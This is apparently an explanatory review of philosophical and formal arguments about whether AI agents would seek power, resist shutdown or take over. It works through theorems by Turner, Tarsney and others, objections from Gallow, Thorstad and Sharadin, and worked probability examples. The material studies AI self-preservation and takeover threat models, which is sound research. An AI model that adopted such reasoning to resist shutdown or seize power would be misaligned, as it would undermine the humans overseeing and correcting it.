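The easily pleased agent removes the one bad outcome, while the other agent boosts the one good outcome. In both cases, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the exceptional one, so both distributions are symmetric. They aren't regular, but regular distributions can come as close to them as we like. An observer who knows only that Tarsney's conditions hold therefore can't tell which choice is more likely.

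An observer who assumes more can often give an answer. If each outcome is independently worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, boosting is better in 62% of cases, removing is better in 17%, and the two are equally good in the rest. Tarsney concludes that convergence will sometimes be no help in predicting what an agent with an unknown goal will do, although this matters less for agents that have a chance of near-absolute power.

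### Why the two verdicts differ

The ladder example shows how much the result depends on whether outcomes are grand worlds. Tarsney treats a cherry as the same outcome whether or not the robot used a ladder to get it, so the robot takes the ladder with probability 1. If outcomes are grand worlds, there are six instead of three, because each fruit can come with or without the ladder. When their values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the robot takes the ladder with a probability of about 66%.

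That is still a majority. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance, but acquiring a tool that makes an agent's actions more reliable does. So Gallow's framework can support some convergence on resources too, though much less than Tarsney's.

Treating cherries obtained by two different methods as unrelated seems too extreme, since an agent that likes cherries will probably like them either way. Treating them as identical, though, rules out any preference about methods. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, and that no subgoal would then be absolutely convergent. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect this dislike than a liking for power. Tarsney therefore suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, but leaves the question open.

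The ladder adds 2.25 to the expected utility of the robot that values the fruits at 10, 5 and 0. Suppose the robot also likes or dislikes using ladders by an amount drawn uniformly from some range. If the range is from −1 to 1, it always takes the ladder. If the range is from −5 to 5, it takes the ladder in 72.5% of cases, and if the range is from −50 to 50, in about 52%. The share always stays above half, but only slightly above if the agent cares much more about its methods than about its results.

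The two philosophers also test different claims. Gallow asks whether convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome, and points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing, as a billion dollars is for most people. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is a convergent subgoal, and defines power so that having it need not come at anyone else's expense. For example, if some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense.

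Thorstad takes Gallow's results to show that establishing a problematic kind of power-seeking requires more substantive assumptions about what agents want. Tarsney's theorems are compatible with this. They show that a few assumptions are enough in some cases, but the assumption that an agent doesn't care how it gets its results is substantive.

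## Goals built from features, similarity and simplicity

Gallow and Tarsney both let a random agent attach any number to any outcome, whatever the outcome is like. Most recognisable goals have more structure. For example, a developer who wants an agent to play Pac-Man gives it points for eating dots rather than choosing a separate number for every possible screen, which would be impossible in an environment with a trillion states.

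Turner raised this problem for the theorems about shuffled reward functions. If we shuffle the values that a dot-eating goal assigns to screens, nearly every version assigns high value to some screens and none to others, with no simple rule behind the pattern. A theorem about most of these versions may therefore be mostly about goals that no developer would specify. Restricting the theorems to more realistic goals can strengthen their guarantee, weaken it or remove it.

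### Goals that depend on a few features

Turner's first example is a small grid where an agent can go left or right and can't come back. On the left, it can stay forever on a blank square or a triangle. On the right, it can stay forever on a blank square, a circle or a star. The agent cares about its long-run average reward, so only the square where it ends up matters.

If each of the five squares has its own value, the right side contains one complete copy of the left side, with one square to spare. The swapping argument therefore guarantees only that at least half of every orbit favours going right. Now suppose the goal depends only on shapes, with one weight each for triangles, circles and stars, and blank squares are always worth nothing. With weights of 5, 2 and −1, the agent goes to whichever shape has the 5. Two of the three shapes are on the right, so four of the six shuffled versions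 favour the right. If all three weights are negative, the agent wants a blank square, and both sides have one. If such ties count in favour of the right, the guaranteed share is two-thirds.

The actual share of goals that favour the right changes less than the guarantee does. If the five squares have independent random values, 60% of goals favour the right and 40% the left. If the three shapes have independent random weights, equally likely to be positive or negative, about 58% favour the right, 29% favour the left, and the rest are indifferent. The ratio of goals favouring the right to those favouring the left therefore rises from 3:2 to 2:1.

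Features can also reduce the majority. If an agent's goal depends only on whether it is alive or dead, there are just two weights to shuffle, so one version favours survival and the other favours death. Turner notes that this can happen even where free assignments of values would favour survival by 1,000 to 1. Features also affect which kind of power is useful. A goal that depends on one yes-or-no feature gives every outcome one of two values. According to Tarsney, an agent whose values form two equal clusters will mainly want to secure an outcome in the better cluster, and won't care much about reaching the very best outcome.

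In another of Turner's grids, the features are the agent's coordinates, x and y, and the goal gives a weight to each. The agent starts at (0, 0). If it goes left, it can stay at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and if it goes right, it can stay at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The two sides look like mirror images, so one might expect each orbit to split evenly. These are the results for three pairs of weights, each in both orders:

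| Weights on x and y | Best value on the left | Best value on the right | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 | −2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 3 | Right |
| −2 and −1 | 3 | −2 | Left |
| −1 and −2 | 3 | −1 | Left |
| 3 and −2 | −1 | 3 | Right |
| −2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Every goal in the first orbit favours going right, and every goal in the second favours going left. Swapping two negative weights leaves both negative, so no shuffle can turn an agent that dislikes high coordinates into one that likes them. No claim that "most" versions favour a particular direction is therefore true in every orbit. If weights are as likely to be negative as positive, half of all goals favour each direction, but if developers only use positive weights, all goals favour the right.

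Signs matter in the same way in StarCraft II, a strategy game where players gather resources and build armies. Turner considers an agent trained on a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game.

- If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as possible, and so to gain power.
- If every weight is negative, it learns to throw away what it has and collect nothing more. After that, it makes no difference to the reward whether the agent loses the game.
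- If every weight is zero, training changes nothing, and the agent plays as badly as it did at the start.

Shuffling the weights between resources never moves an agent from one of these groups to another. The share of goals that favour power therefore depends on how often every weight is negative or zero. If a coin toss decides the sign of each weight, 75% of goals have at least one positive weight with two resources, and 97% with five.

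Reversing the sign of a goal doesn't always reverse its subgoals. A reader objected that an agent with only negative weights might still seek power. If it started with a large stock of resources and its opponent could stop it from spending them, it might do best to cripple the opponent first. Turner answered that players of the real game start with very little, and that what negative weights imply depends on the particular game. Another commenter gave a similar example, a chess variant in which players try to force their opponent to checkmate them. The first half reportedly looks much like ordinary chess, since a player needs a dominant position to force an opponent to do anything.

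How well the agent learns also matters. In a similar example from the game Minecraft, the reward depends on how much iron ore and coal is in chests near the starting point after two days of game time. A positive weight should lead a good learner to stay alive, because it has to mine the ore and carry it back. A poor learner may never put any ore in a chest, and then the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

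### Which shuffles produce plausible goals

Turner also stated a general condition under which the theorems still hold when only some goals are plausible. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger set that contains n copies of A, each with its own shuffle. If a plausible goal makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B, each of the n shuffles must turn it into another plausible goal. When this condition holds, at least n times as many plausible goals favour B as favour A within every orbit. The condition is a one-sided form of what mathematicians call closure, because only the plausible goals that favour A have to stay plausible when shuffled.

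The robot choosing between a cherry in one box and a banana and an apple in another shows how the guarantee can weaken. Suppose its designers might want it to prefer cherries or bananas, but would never make apples its favourite. Swapping the values of the cherry and the banana turns each plausible cherry-lover into a plausible banana-lover, but swapping those of the cherry and the apple produces an implausible apple-lover. With only one usable swap, the guaranteed share of goals favouring the second box falls from two-thirds to one-half. If bananas are implausible favourites too, there is no guarantee at all.

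The condition is one-sided because plausible goals that favour B don't need plausible partners. In StarCraft, for example, if every plausible goal has at least one positive weight, all of them favour gathering resources, so the condition is met. Adding plausible goals that favour A makes the condition harder to meet.

There is also a test for whether a symmetry of the environment carries over to goals built from features. The symmetry carries over if, for every state, swapping the labels in the state's list of features gives the feature list of its partner on the other side. In the grid with shapes, a triangle's partner is a circle, and swapping the labels also turns a triangle into a circle. In the grid with negative coordinates, the symmetry doesn't carry over, because the partner of (−1, 0) is (1, 0), but swapping the coordinates of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1).

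Turner thought people's methods of specifying objectives were flexible enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations. This is a judgement about what developers could specify. The StarCraft and Minecraft examples don't test it, because their conclusions follow from the signs of the weights without any shuffling.

Thorstad applies a stricter test by asking whether an agent could easily have had the shuffled goal. Thorstad doubts that an agent that wants to shut down is merely lucky, as the orbit theorems suggest on their most natural reading. On that reading, a slightly different design or training environment could have given the agent one of the many shuffled goals that favour survival. But someone who would rather help the old lady than rob her could not easily have had those two values reversed, even with different parents and genes. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't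 include learning, so it can't show which goals an agent could easily have had instead of its own. A goal can therefore be plausible enough to belong in the set even if a particular system could not easily have had it.

### Valuing similar outcomes alike

Gallow's assumption of independent values seemed unrealistic to commenters, because an agent that likes a world with 1,000 whales will probably like one with 1,001.

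To see how much independence matters, suppose one outcome follows from shutdown and 99 follow from survival. The agent's value for each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If all 100 values are independent, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so 99% of goals favour survival.

Now let the values of the survival outcomes be correlated. At a correlation of 0, knowing one value tells us nothing about another, and at a correlation of 1 they are always equal. If ρ is the correlation between any two survival outcomes and r is the correlation between each of them and shutdown, the share of goals that favour survival is

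E[Φ(M · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ − 2r)))]

Here M is the highest of 99 independent standard normal values, which is about 2.5 on average, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. The formula gives these shares:

| Correlation between survival outcomes | Correlation with shutdown | Goals that favour survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 72% |
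| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% |

In the first four rows, the share of goals that favour survival falls because near-duplicate outcomes give an agent little extra choice. At a correlation of 1, the 99 ways of surviving amount to a single outcome. The same is true of a large Dreamland for an agent that doesn't care which sheep it counts. Adding more near-duplicates raises the share only slowly. With a million survival outcomes and a correlation of 0.9, about 87% of goals favour survival.

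The last two rows show that similarity reduces the share only if the survival outcomes resemble one another more than they resemble shutdown. If every outcome, including shutdown, is equally similar to every other, the agent's liking for what they have in common doesn't affect its choice. An agent that cares mostly about its own operation may see the survival outcomes as more like one another than like shutdown. An agent that cares about whales might see little difference between shutting down and surviving but leaving the whales alone, and a much larger difference between either of these and protecting them.

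Tarsney's conditions allow for correlated values, but they also require symmetry, which only the first and last rows have. In the other rows, shuffling the outcomes would change which ones are alike. One commenter on Gallow's draft suggested a Gaussian process, a distribution in which every outcome's value is normally distributed and the values of more similar outcomes are more strongly correlated.

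Some of Gallow's results would still hold after this change. If all the values have the same average, reflecting them around it still gives an equally likely set of desires, so the agent is still equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But the bias towards leaving less to chance would often get weaker, because an agent has little reason to care about uncertainty between worlds that it values almost equally. When values are independent, the expected utility of an act that leads to any of four equally likely worlds has half the standard deviation of one that leads to a single world for certain. When the four worlds' values have a correlation of 0.9, it has 96% of the single-world act's standard deviation.

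Similarity between outcomes can also create convergence that would not occur if their values were independent. In the earlier example of an agent that could improve its technology, better technology allowed larger changes to the world but not a greater number of them. In a simplified version, the agent can reach three outcomes by making small changes or three others by making large changes. If all six values are independent, each option is best for half of all goals. But small changes lead to similar outcomes, so their values should be correlated. If that correlation is 0.9 and the other three values are still independent, about 68% of goals favour the larger changes, because the best of three very different outcomes tends to be better than the best of three nearly identical ones.

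### Giving simple goals more weight

A simplicity prior gives more weight to goals that have shorter descriptions. In the standard version, a goal's description length is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that specifies it, called the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the goal's weight, so a goal that needs 20 bits has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 10.

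A prior that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in its description can cancel out a large majority. Suppose each possible goal rewards only one outcome, which is either shutdown or one of 1,024 ways of surviving. If all these goals have equal weight, the survival goals hold 99.9% of the total. Now suppose the goals are described in a code where 0 means "reward shutdown" and 1 means "reward a way of surviving", followed by ten bits that specify which one. The shutdown goal takes one bit and has a weight of 1/2. Each survival goal takes eleven bits and has a weight of 1/2,048, so together they also have a weight of 1/2. With about a million ways of surviving, specifying one would take twenty bits instead of ten, and the survival goals' combined weight would still be 1/2.

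This result depends on the code giving shutdown a very short name. A code that numbered all 1,025 outcomes would give every goal a description of about the same length and restore the original majority. Translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, equal to the length of the translating program. That may be negligible for a goal that takes a million bits to describe, but ten bits is a factor of 1,024, which is enough to decide this example.

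*Scheming AIs* (2023) notes another difficulty, that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it for every goal. It also distinguishes a trivial use of "simple" from a substantive one. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely, given some independent notion of simplicity. If "simpler" just means "more likely", the claim is true by definition and uninformative. Likewise, we can use a simplicity prior to judge which goals are likely only if we can tell which ones are simple without already knowing how likely they are.

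When a reader asked whether the results about flipping pixels would hold under a simplicity prior, Shah at first answered that they probably would. The argument started with a goal that favours dying and N ways of shuffling its values, each of which produces a goal that favours survival. A program for a shuffled goal could be the original program plus shuffling instructions, which Shah assumed would add only a small constant number of bits, c. Each shuffled goal would then have at least 1/2^c of the original's weight, so the N shuffled goals together would have at least N/2^c times its weight, which is a large majority if N is large enough.

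Another participant pointed out that the program also has to specify which of the N shuffles to apply. This takes about log₂ N bits, so the guaranteed total becomes

N × 2^−(c + log₂ N) = 2^−c

times the original weight. The N has cancelled out, so having more shuffles doesn't help. Shah accepted this and fell back on a weaker conclusion, that goals favouring survival might be slightly less probable than the others at worst. But that too required c to be small. The participant answered that the program needs a description of the whole environment to work out which shuffles have the right effect, and that even for a very simple environment this would take far more than 100 bits. Since 2^−100 is about 10^−30, the argument guarantees practically nothing. Shah then withdrew the original claim, but still thought that similar results were likely to hold in practice, with a smaller effect.

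As the participant acknowledged, the argument's failure isn't evidence against convergence either. The argument only sets a lower limit on the weight of the goals that favour survival. Their real weight may be much higher, because many of them have short descriptions of their own. For example, "eat as many dots as possible" is short and doesn't need to be described as a shuffled version of a goal that favours dying.

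Whether simple goals mostly favour power depends partly on what goals can be about. Turner argued that a simplicity prior would not restore convergence for goals about whole histories of actions and observations. A short program can reward an agent for taking a given action at a given time, and such programs can make any sequence of actions optimal. In the dispute about the device that records every command, its inventor expected a simplicity prior to restore convergence. Turner did not find this obvious, because there are many simple ways to reward what the record contains. The inventor answered that very few goals that depend on a long record have short descriptions. Neither calculated the total weight the prior would give to each kind of goal.

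The inventor also suggested redefining the instrumental convergence thesis by replacing "a wide range of final goals" with reward functions weighted by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues them. The inventor took this to mean using a simplicity prior, but that further assumes we are more likely to encounter AIs with simpler goals. How often real systems end up with simple goals depends on how people build and train them.

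Nobody seems to have proved the kind of theorem Shah had in mind yet, and Tarsney's results come closest. A simplicity prior isn't symmetric, because shuffling a goal's values usually changes the length of its description, so the two results that rely on relabelled copies don't apply. The other two don't use symmetry. One of them implies that an agent will always take a free ladder unless it is indifferent between all the fruits. Tarsney excludes complete indifference, but this exception matters more than usual here because complete indifference has one of the shortest descriptions of any goal, so a simplicity prior would give it a lot of weight.

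The result about inclusion also requires some weight on goals close to any given goal. A simplicity prior provides this, because some program specifies a goal as close to the given one as we like. So an agent is still more likely to choose survival than death if survival leaves open everything that death would bring about. In the example with the code, this condition holds if a surviving agent could also bring about the shutdown outcome later. Half of the weight is on goals that reward shutdown, and agents with those goals can then get what they want either way. If they choose at random between survival and shutdown, the probability of survival is 75%, however many ways of surviving there are.

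## How many goals favour power and how strongly

In most of the examples so far, the option that opened up more outcomes had no drawbacks. The robot didn't have to fight anyone for the second box, and the pixel agent gave up nothing to survive. Real attempts to gain power take time, can fail, and may harm others. A goal that favours power when there are no drawbacks may not favour it when there are.

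We need to separate prevalence from strength. Prevalence is the share of goals, under a stated measure, that favour a subgoal. Strength is how much sacrifice or risk a given goal would justify to achieve that subgoal. Some authors use "strength" for prevalence. Tarsney, for example, describes weak, strict and absolute convergence as differing in strength, but defines them by how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful option, not by what the agent would give up for that option.

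### An attempt that might fail

Suppose an agent can refuse power, which leads to one outcome, or seek it, which lets the agent choose among nine others. The values of the ten outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If seeking power always works and doesn't lower the value of any outcome, the agent refuses only when the outcome of refusing is its favourite of the ten, so 90% of goals favour seeking power.

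Now suppose the attempt succeeds half of the time and failure is worth 0, the lowest possible value. Let x be the value of refusing and M the value of the best of the nine other outcomes. Seeking power then has an expected value of 0.5M, so a goal favours it if x is below 0.5M. Since x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 0.5M for a given M. M is 0.9 on average, so 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of goals favour seeking power.

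The same steps work for any chance of success q and any number of outcomes n:

Share of goals that favour seeking power = q · n/(n + 1)

The second factor, the bound from the theorems about shuffled goals, can't exceed 1. With a million outcomes, 99.9999% of goals favour power if the choice is free, but slightly less than 50% do if the odds of success are even. Once the number of outcomes is fairly large, adding more makes almost no difference, and the share is roughly the chance of success.

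This assumes that failure is as bad as possible. If failure only leaves the agent where it would have been anyway, it has nothing to lose by trying:

| What the agent gets if it fails | Goals that favour seeking power, 50% chance of success | Goals that favour seeking power, 10% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome it would have got by refusing | 90% | 90% |
| An eleventh outcome with its own random value | 70% | 54% |
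| An outcome worth 0 | 45% | 9% |

We can also work out how strongly each goal favours power. If failure is worth 0, an agent that values refusing at x and its best alternative at M would accept a chance of failure of up to 1 − x/M. When the best alternative is worth 0.9, that limit is 78% if refusing is worth 0.2, but less than 6% if refusing is worth 0.85. Both goals count equally towards the 90%.

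### When nearly every goal favours power weakly

In another example, power opens 999 outcomes instead of nine, and the value of every outcome, including refusal, is a random number between 0.99 and 1. Failure is still worth 0. An agent with such a goal is like someone who would be about equally happy in any of a thousand jobs but miserable in prison. If seeking power carries no risk of failure, 99.9% of goals favour it. But no goal would justify more than a 1% chance of failure, because the agent can gain at most 0.01 and would lose at least 0.99. No goal favours an attempt with even odds of success, although 45% did in the first example.

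A small share of goals can also favour power strongly. Suppose 5% of goals give refusal a value of 0 and one of the other outcomes a value of 1, while the remaining 95% give refusal the highest value. Then only 5% of goals favour power, even if gaining it has no downside, but those goals would justify almost any risk of failure.

Even when convergence is absolute, meaning that a random agent chooses power with probability 1, its strength can be very low. The robot that valued the fruits at 10, 5 and 0 would accept up to a 26% risk of ending up with its least favourite in exchange for a ladder that raised its chance of success from 50% to 80%. Suppose a worse ladder raises that chance only to 50.2% and lowers the chance of each other fruit from 25% to 24.9%. All robots that aren't indifferent between the fruits will still take it if they give up nothing for it. But the first robot's expected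 utility rises only from 6.25 to 6.265, so it would accept a risk of only about 0.2%.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that power, technology and resources would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent if it had them. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's wording presents the second as following from the first, but Gallow objects that it doesn't. Gallow could achieve many things with a billion dollars but is unlikely to try to get it, because the attempt would probably fail and would take time that Gallow values more than the money.

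Gallow thinks people often confuse the two claims by saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain power. They can defend the phrase in the first sense, which is easier, and then use it in the second sense to predict what the agent will do.

Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources could have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for a human, so the agent would be more willing to try. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer for drawbacks such as lost time or having to deceive people, but it is less convincing for the risk of failure. How bad failure would be depends on the agent's goals, but the chance of failure depends largely on its abilities, and a more capable agent will often be less likely to fail whatever it wants.

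Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them for something that would greatly help with the others.

The philosopher Carlsmith thinks advanced AI could well seek power dangerously, but agrees that it isn't enough to show that an agent has some incentive to do so. Carlsmith compares the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the chance of success and on the agent's motives: how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how much it dislikes failing.

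Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values her present life at 0.6, the money and life on the run at 0.9, and getting caught at 0.1, and that her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 0.1 whether or not she succeeds. Trying is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so she stays honest. She would try to steal the money only if her chance of success were above 75%. A pay rise that made her present life worth 0.7 would raise this threshold to 87.5%.

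### What it takes to promote a goal

The first of Gallow's two claims is also more complicated than it looks. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the main accounts supports a dangerous version of the thesis.

On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But we have to say what we are comparing the action with. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to succeed. Sharadin gives the example of a job applicant who will get the post unless they follow up on their application. He proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action.

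Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal if the alternative is to acquire none. But Sharadin points out that an agent will rarely face that choice, so a reason to prefer extreme amounts to none isn't very alarming. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be alarming, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million dollars.

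On the other account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. Having more money doesn't make the world more like one in which you have bought the gum, so this account doesn't support the thesis either.

Some goals are open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and more resources might always help with those. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Sharadin also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, as Gallow does. Trying to acquire extreme amounts is usually harder than trying to acquire moderate amounts and can go wrong in worse ways.

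One could object that a million dollars would make the buyer slightly more likely to get the gum, since they could pay the shopkeeper to stay open late. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking whether it has made 32 paperclips is a similar case. Counting such tiny improvements could bring prevalence back up to nearly 100%, but strength would remain tiny. Sharadin thinks that convergent reasons to do dangerous things, if they exist at all, are probably very weak.

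The moderate option also makes a large difference in the worked example. Suppose an agent that refuses power can still choose among k outcomes instead of having only one. A goal favours seeking power only if all k of their values are below qM, which has probability (qM)^k. Averaging this over M gives q^k · n/(n + k). With nine outcomes available to an agent that succeeds, the shares are:

| Outcomes available after refusing | Success is certain | 90% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
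| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 9% |
| 9 | 50% | 19% | 0.1% |

Giving the agent three outcomes instead of one reduces the share by only a sixth if success is certain, but by almost four-fifths if the odds are even, because the agent has more to lose. Sharadin suggests a basic income for every agent, human or artificial, as one way to provide a moderate option. On these figures, it would deter agents that might fail far more than agents that are sure to succeed.

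### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. **Goal Realization:** several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

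The first two correspond roughly to Gallow's, and the third adds a requirement about strength. Most people pursue money to some extent, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't find world domination very appealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems mostly support the others. He writes that some theorems establish Goal Pursuit only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not for gaining power. Others show that an agent has some incentive to pursue a subgoal, or will pursue it to some extent, but not that it will go far enough to disempower humanity.

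Thorstad calls this premise shifting. The claim that AI systems would avoid shutdown matters to the larger argument as a reply to people who say we could just switch off a system that was trying to disempower humanity. That reply assumes the system has this aim and doesn't explain why it would. Thorstad grants that avoiding shutdown could lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents thought they had to disempower humanity to stay switched on. But the theorems don't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown.

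How strongly an agent must favour power to cause a catastrophe depends on what it weighs against power. Suppose the resources that humans use would add only 0.001 to an agent's utility. If leaving humans alone is worth 0.01 to it, it will leave them alone. If it doesn't care about humans at all, and would lose and risk nothing by taking the resources, it will take them. Weak reasons to gain power are therefore reassuring only if the agent has stronger reasons not to.

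Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early formal model around this possibility in 2015. Their agent divides resources between regions of the universe and tries to maximise total utility across them. It prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that a premise of this kind might establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but says the result would come from how the agent makes trade-offs, not from instrumental convergence.

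Thorstad similarly points out that misalignment can be very slight. An AI system that wanted people to drink a little too much green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't be an existential threat. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to pose one. An agent could give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or it could value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of progress towards it would outweigh that harm.

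### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney argues that convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of nearly unlimited power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than this, because it could choose its favourite outcome. Absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small reduction in an agent's power causes only a small reduction in the expected utility it can obtain.

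How much risk an agent would take to gain near-absolute power depends on what it can expect without seeking it. Suppose such power gives the agent a 99% chance of its favourite outcome, worth 1, and a 1% chance of an outcome worth 0, and that trying and failing to gain power is also worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.2 without seeking power, it would accept a failure rate of up to 80%. If it can expect 0.95, it would accept only 4%. Tarsney accordingly makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power is very costly.

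Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about an AI system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would face little risk of failure and could probably find a method that didn't conflict with its inhibitions. It would then need only some advantage in having taken over, compared with its best alternative, and very weak forms of instrumental convergence might provide one.

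Most of the objections in this section are weaker in that situation. Gallow's point about the drawbacks of pursuing a billion dollars matters less if the pursuit is easy and safe, and so does Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them. Thorstad's bank robbery example still applies, because it already assumes that the robbery would succeed. An agent that cares enough about people would leave them in control even if it could easily take over.

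Tarsney thinks convergence may tell us relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and often means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could end up able to take over easily, especially if AI develops quickly, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent this.

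The 45% in the worked example is close to the 50/50 chance that Tarsney considers more than enough to worry about. If half of the attempts succeed, about 22% of the agents end up with power. At a 10% chance of success, 9% of the agents try and about 1% succeed. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would cover agents that have a limited chance of success and much to lose if they fail, but that we would first need good reasons to choose a particular distribution over their goals.

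An agent may like or dislike seeking power for its own sake, just as the robot cared about using ladders. If this preference adds a random value between −1 and 1, the share of goals that favour seeking power in the worked example moves towards one half. It falls from 90% to 70% if success is certain, and rises from 45% to 47.5% if the chance of success is 50%.

An aversion that all the agents share has a much larger effect:

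| Utility lost by seeking power | Goals that favour it if success is certain | Goals that favour it at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Developers who had trained such an aversion into their agents could expect all of them to share it, provided that the training had worked.

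## The goals that training produces

Gallow asked for a better distribution over desires, and one commenter replied that the only non-arbitrary measure is the one the actual training procedure induces. The commenter added that this measure is far from obviously malign in the way convergence arguments assume.

In principle, developers could find this measure by experiment. Suppose they train 1,000 agents by the same method, varying only the random starting point and the order of the training data, and 30 resist shutdown. The share that matters to these developers is about 3%, whatever share of all possible goals favours survival. But another training method would have its own measure. It can also be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned, because several goals may fit everything it has done so far.

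### What a reward does to a network

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. In reinforcement learning, the network typically takes in the agent's situation and gives each action a probability. After the agent acts, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each parameter would affect the probability of that action. It then moves the parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, by a small step whose size depends on the reward.

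Suppose a network has only one parameter, θ, and the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% at θ = 0. In a simple version of the method, each move to the right increases θ by the reward times the current probability of going left. If the reward is 1, the first move to the right raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of going right to 62%. The second raises them to 0.88 and 71%. With a reward of 0.5, the first increase in θ would have been half as large. Going left earns no reward, so it leaves θ unchanged. Many current methods instead use the difference between the reward and what the agent was expected to get, so the updates shrink toward zero once the agent reliably does as well as expected.

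The reward affects the network only through these updates. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way. An agent that has learned to go right may want a coin at the right-hand end of the level, or want to reach the end, or have no goal and go right out of habit. The developers could have set the rewards in states the agent never visited to any value and got the same network.

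This is one of two reasons Turner came to call the post about pixels "practically irrelevant to alignment". The other is that real policies are not optimal. Turner later wrote of misdirecting thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. The best argument Turner knows for that idea is that human brains use reinforcement learning and that people often care about something closely tied to their own reward signals.

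Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan with an internal utility function. But applying them to trained agents requires knowing which internal utility functions training produces. Ngo had raised this problem years earlier, in an exchange that Turner later regretted not taking more seriously. He pointed out that the goals agents might learn could be distributed very differently from reward functions. For example, gradient-based training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then do well without developing convergent subgoals.

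### A random pick from the goals that fit

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to extend the theorems to learned goals. It grants that an agent may not learn the training reward, and that training shapes what it does learn. Its main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted everything that happened in training.

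The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that the agent has learned a goal, and represent it by a reward function that may differ from the one used in training.
2. Call a reward function compatible with training if, in every state the agent visited, it makes the trained agent's action the best one.
3. Put the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. Assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, and that no reward is negative.
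4. Take a compatible reward function that makes shutdown the best action. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent now prefers to stay on.
5. The new reward function is still compatible, because the swap changed only the rewards of states that the agent never visited.
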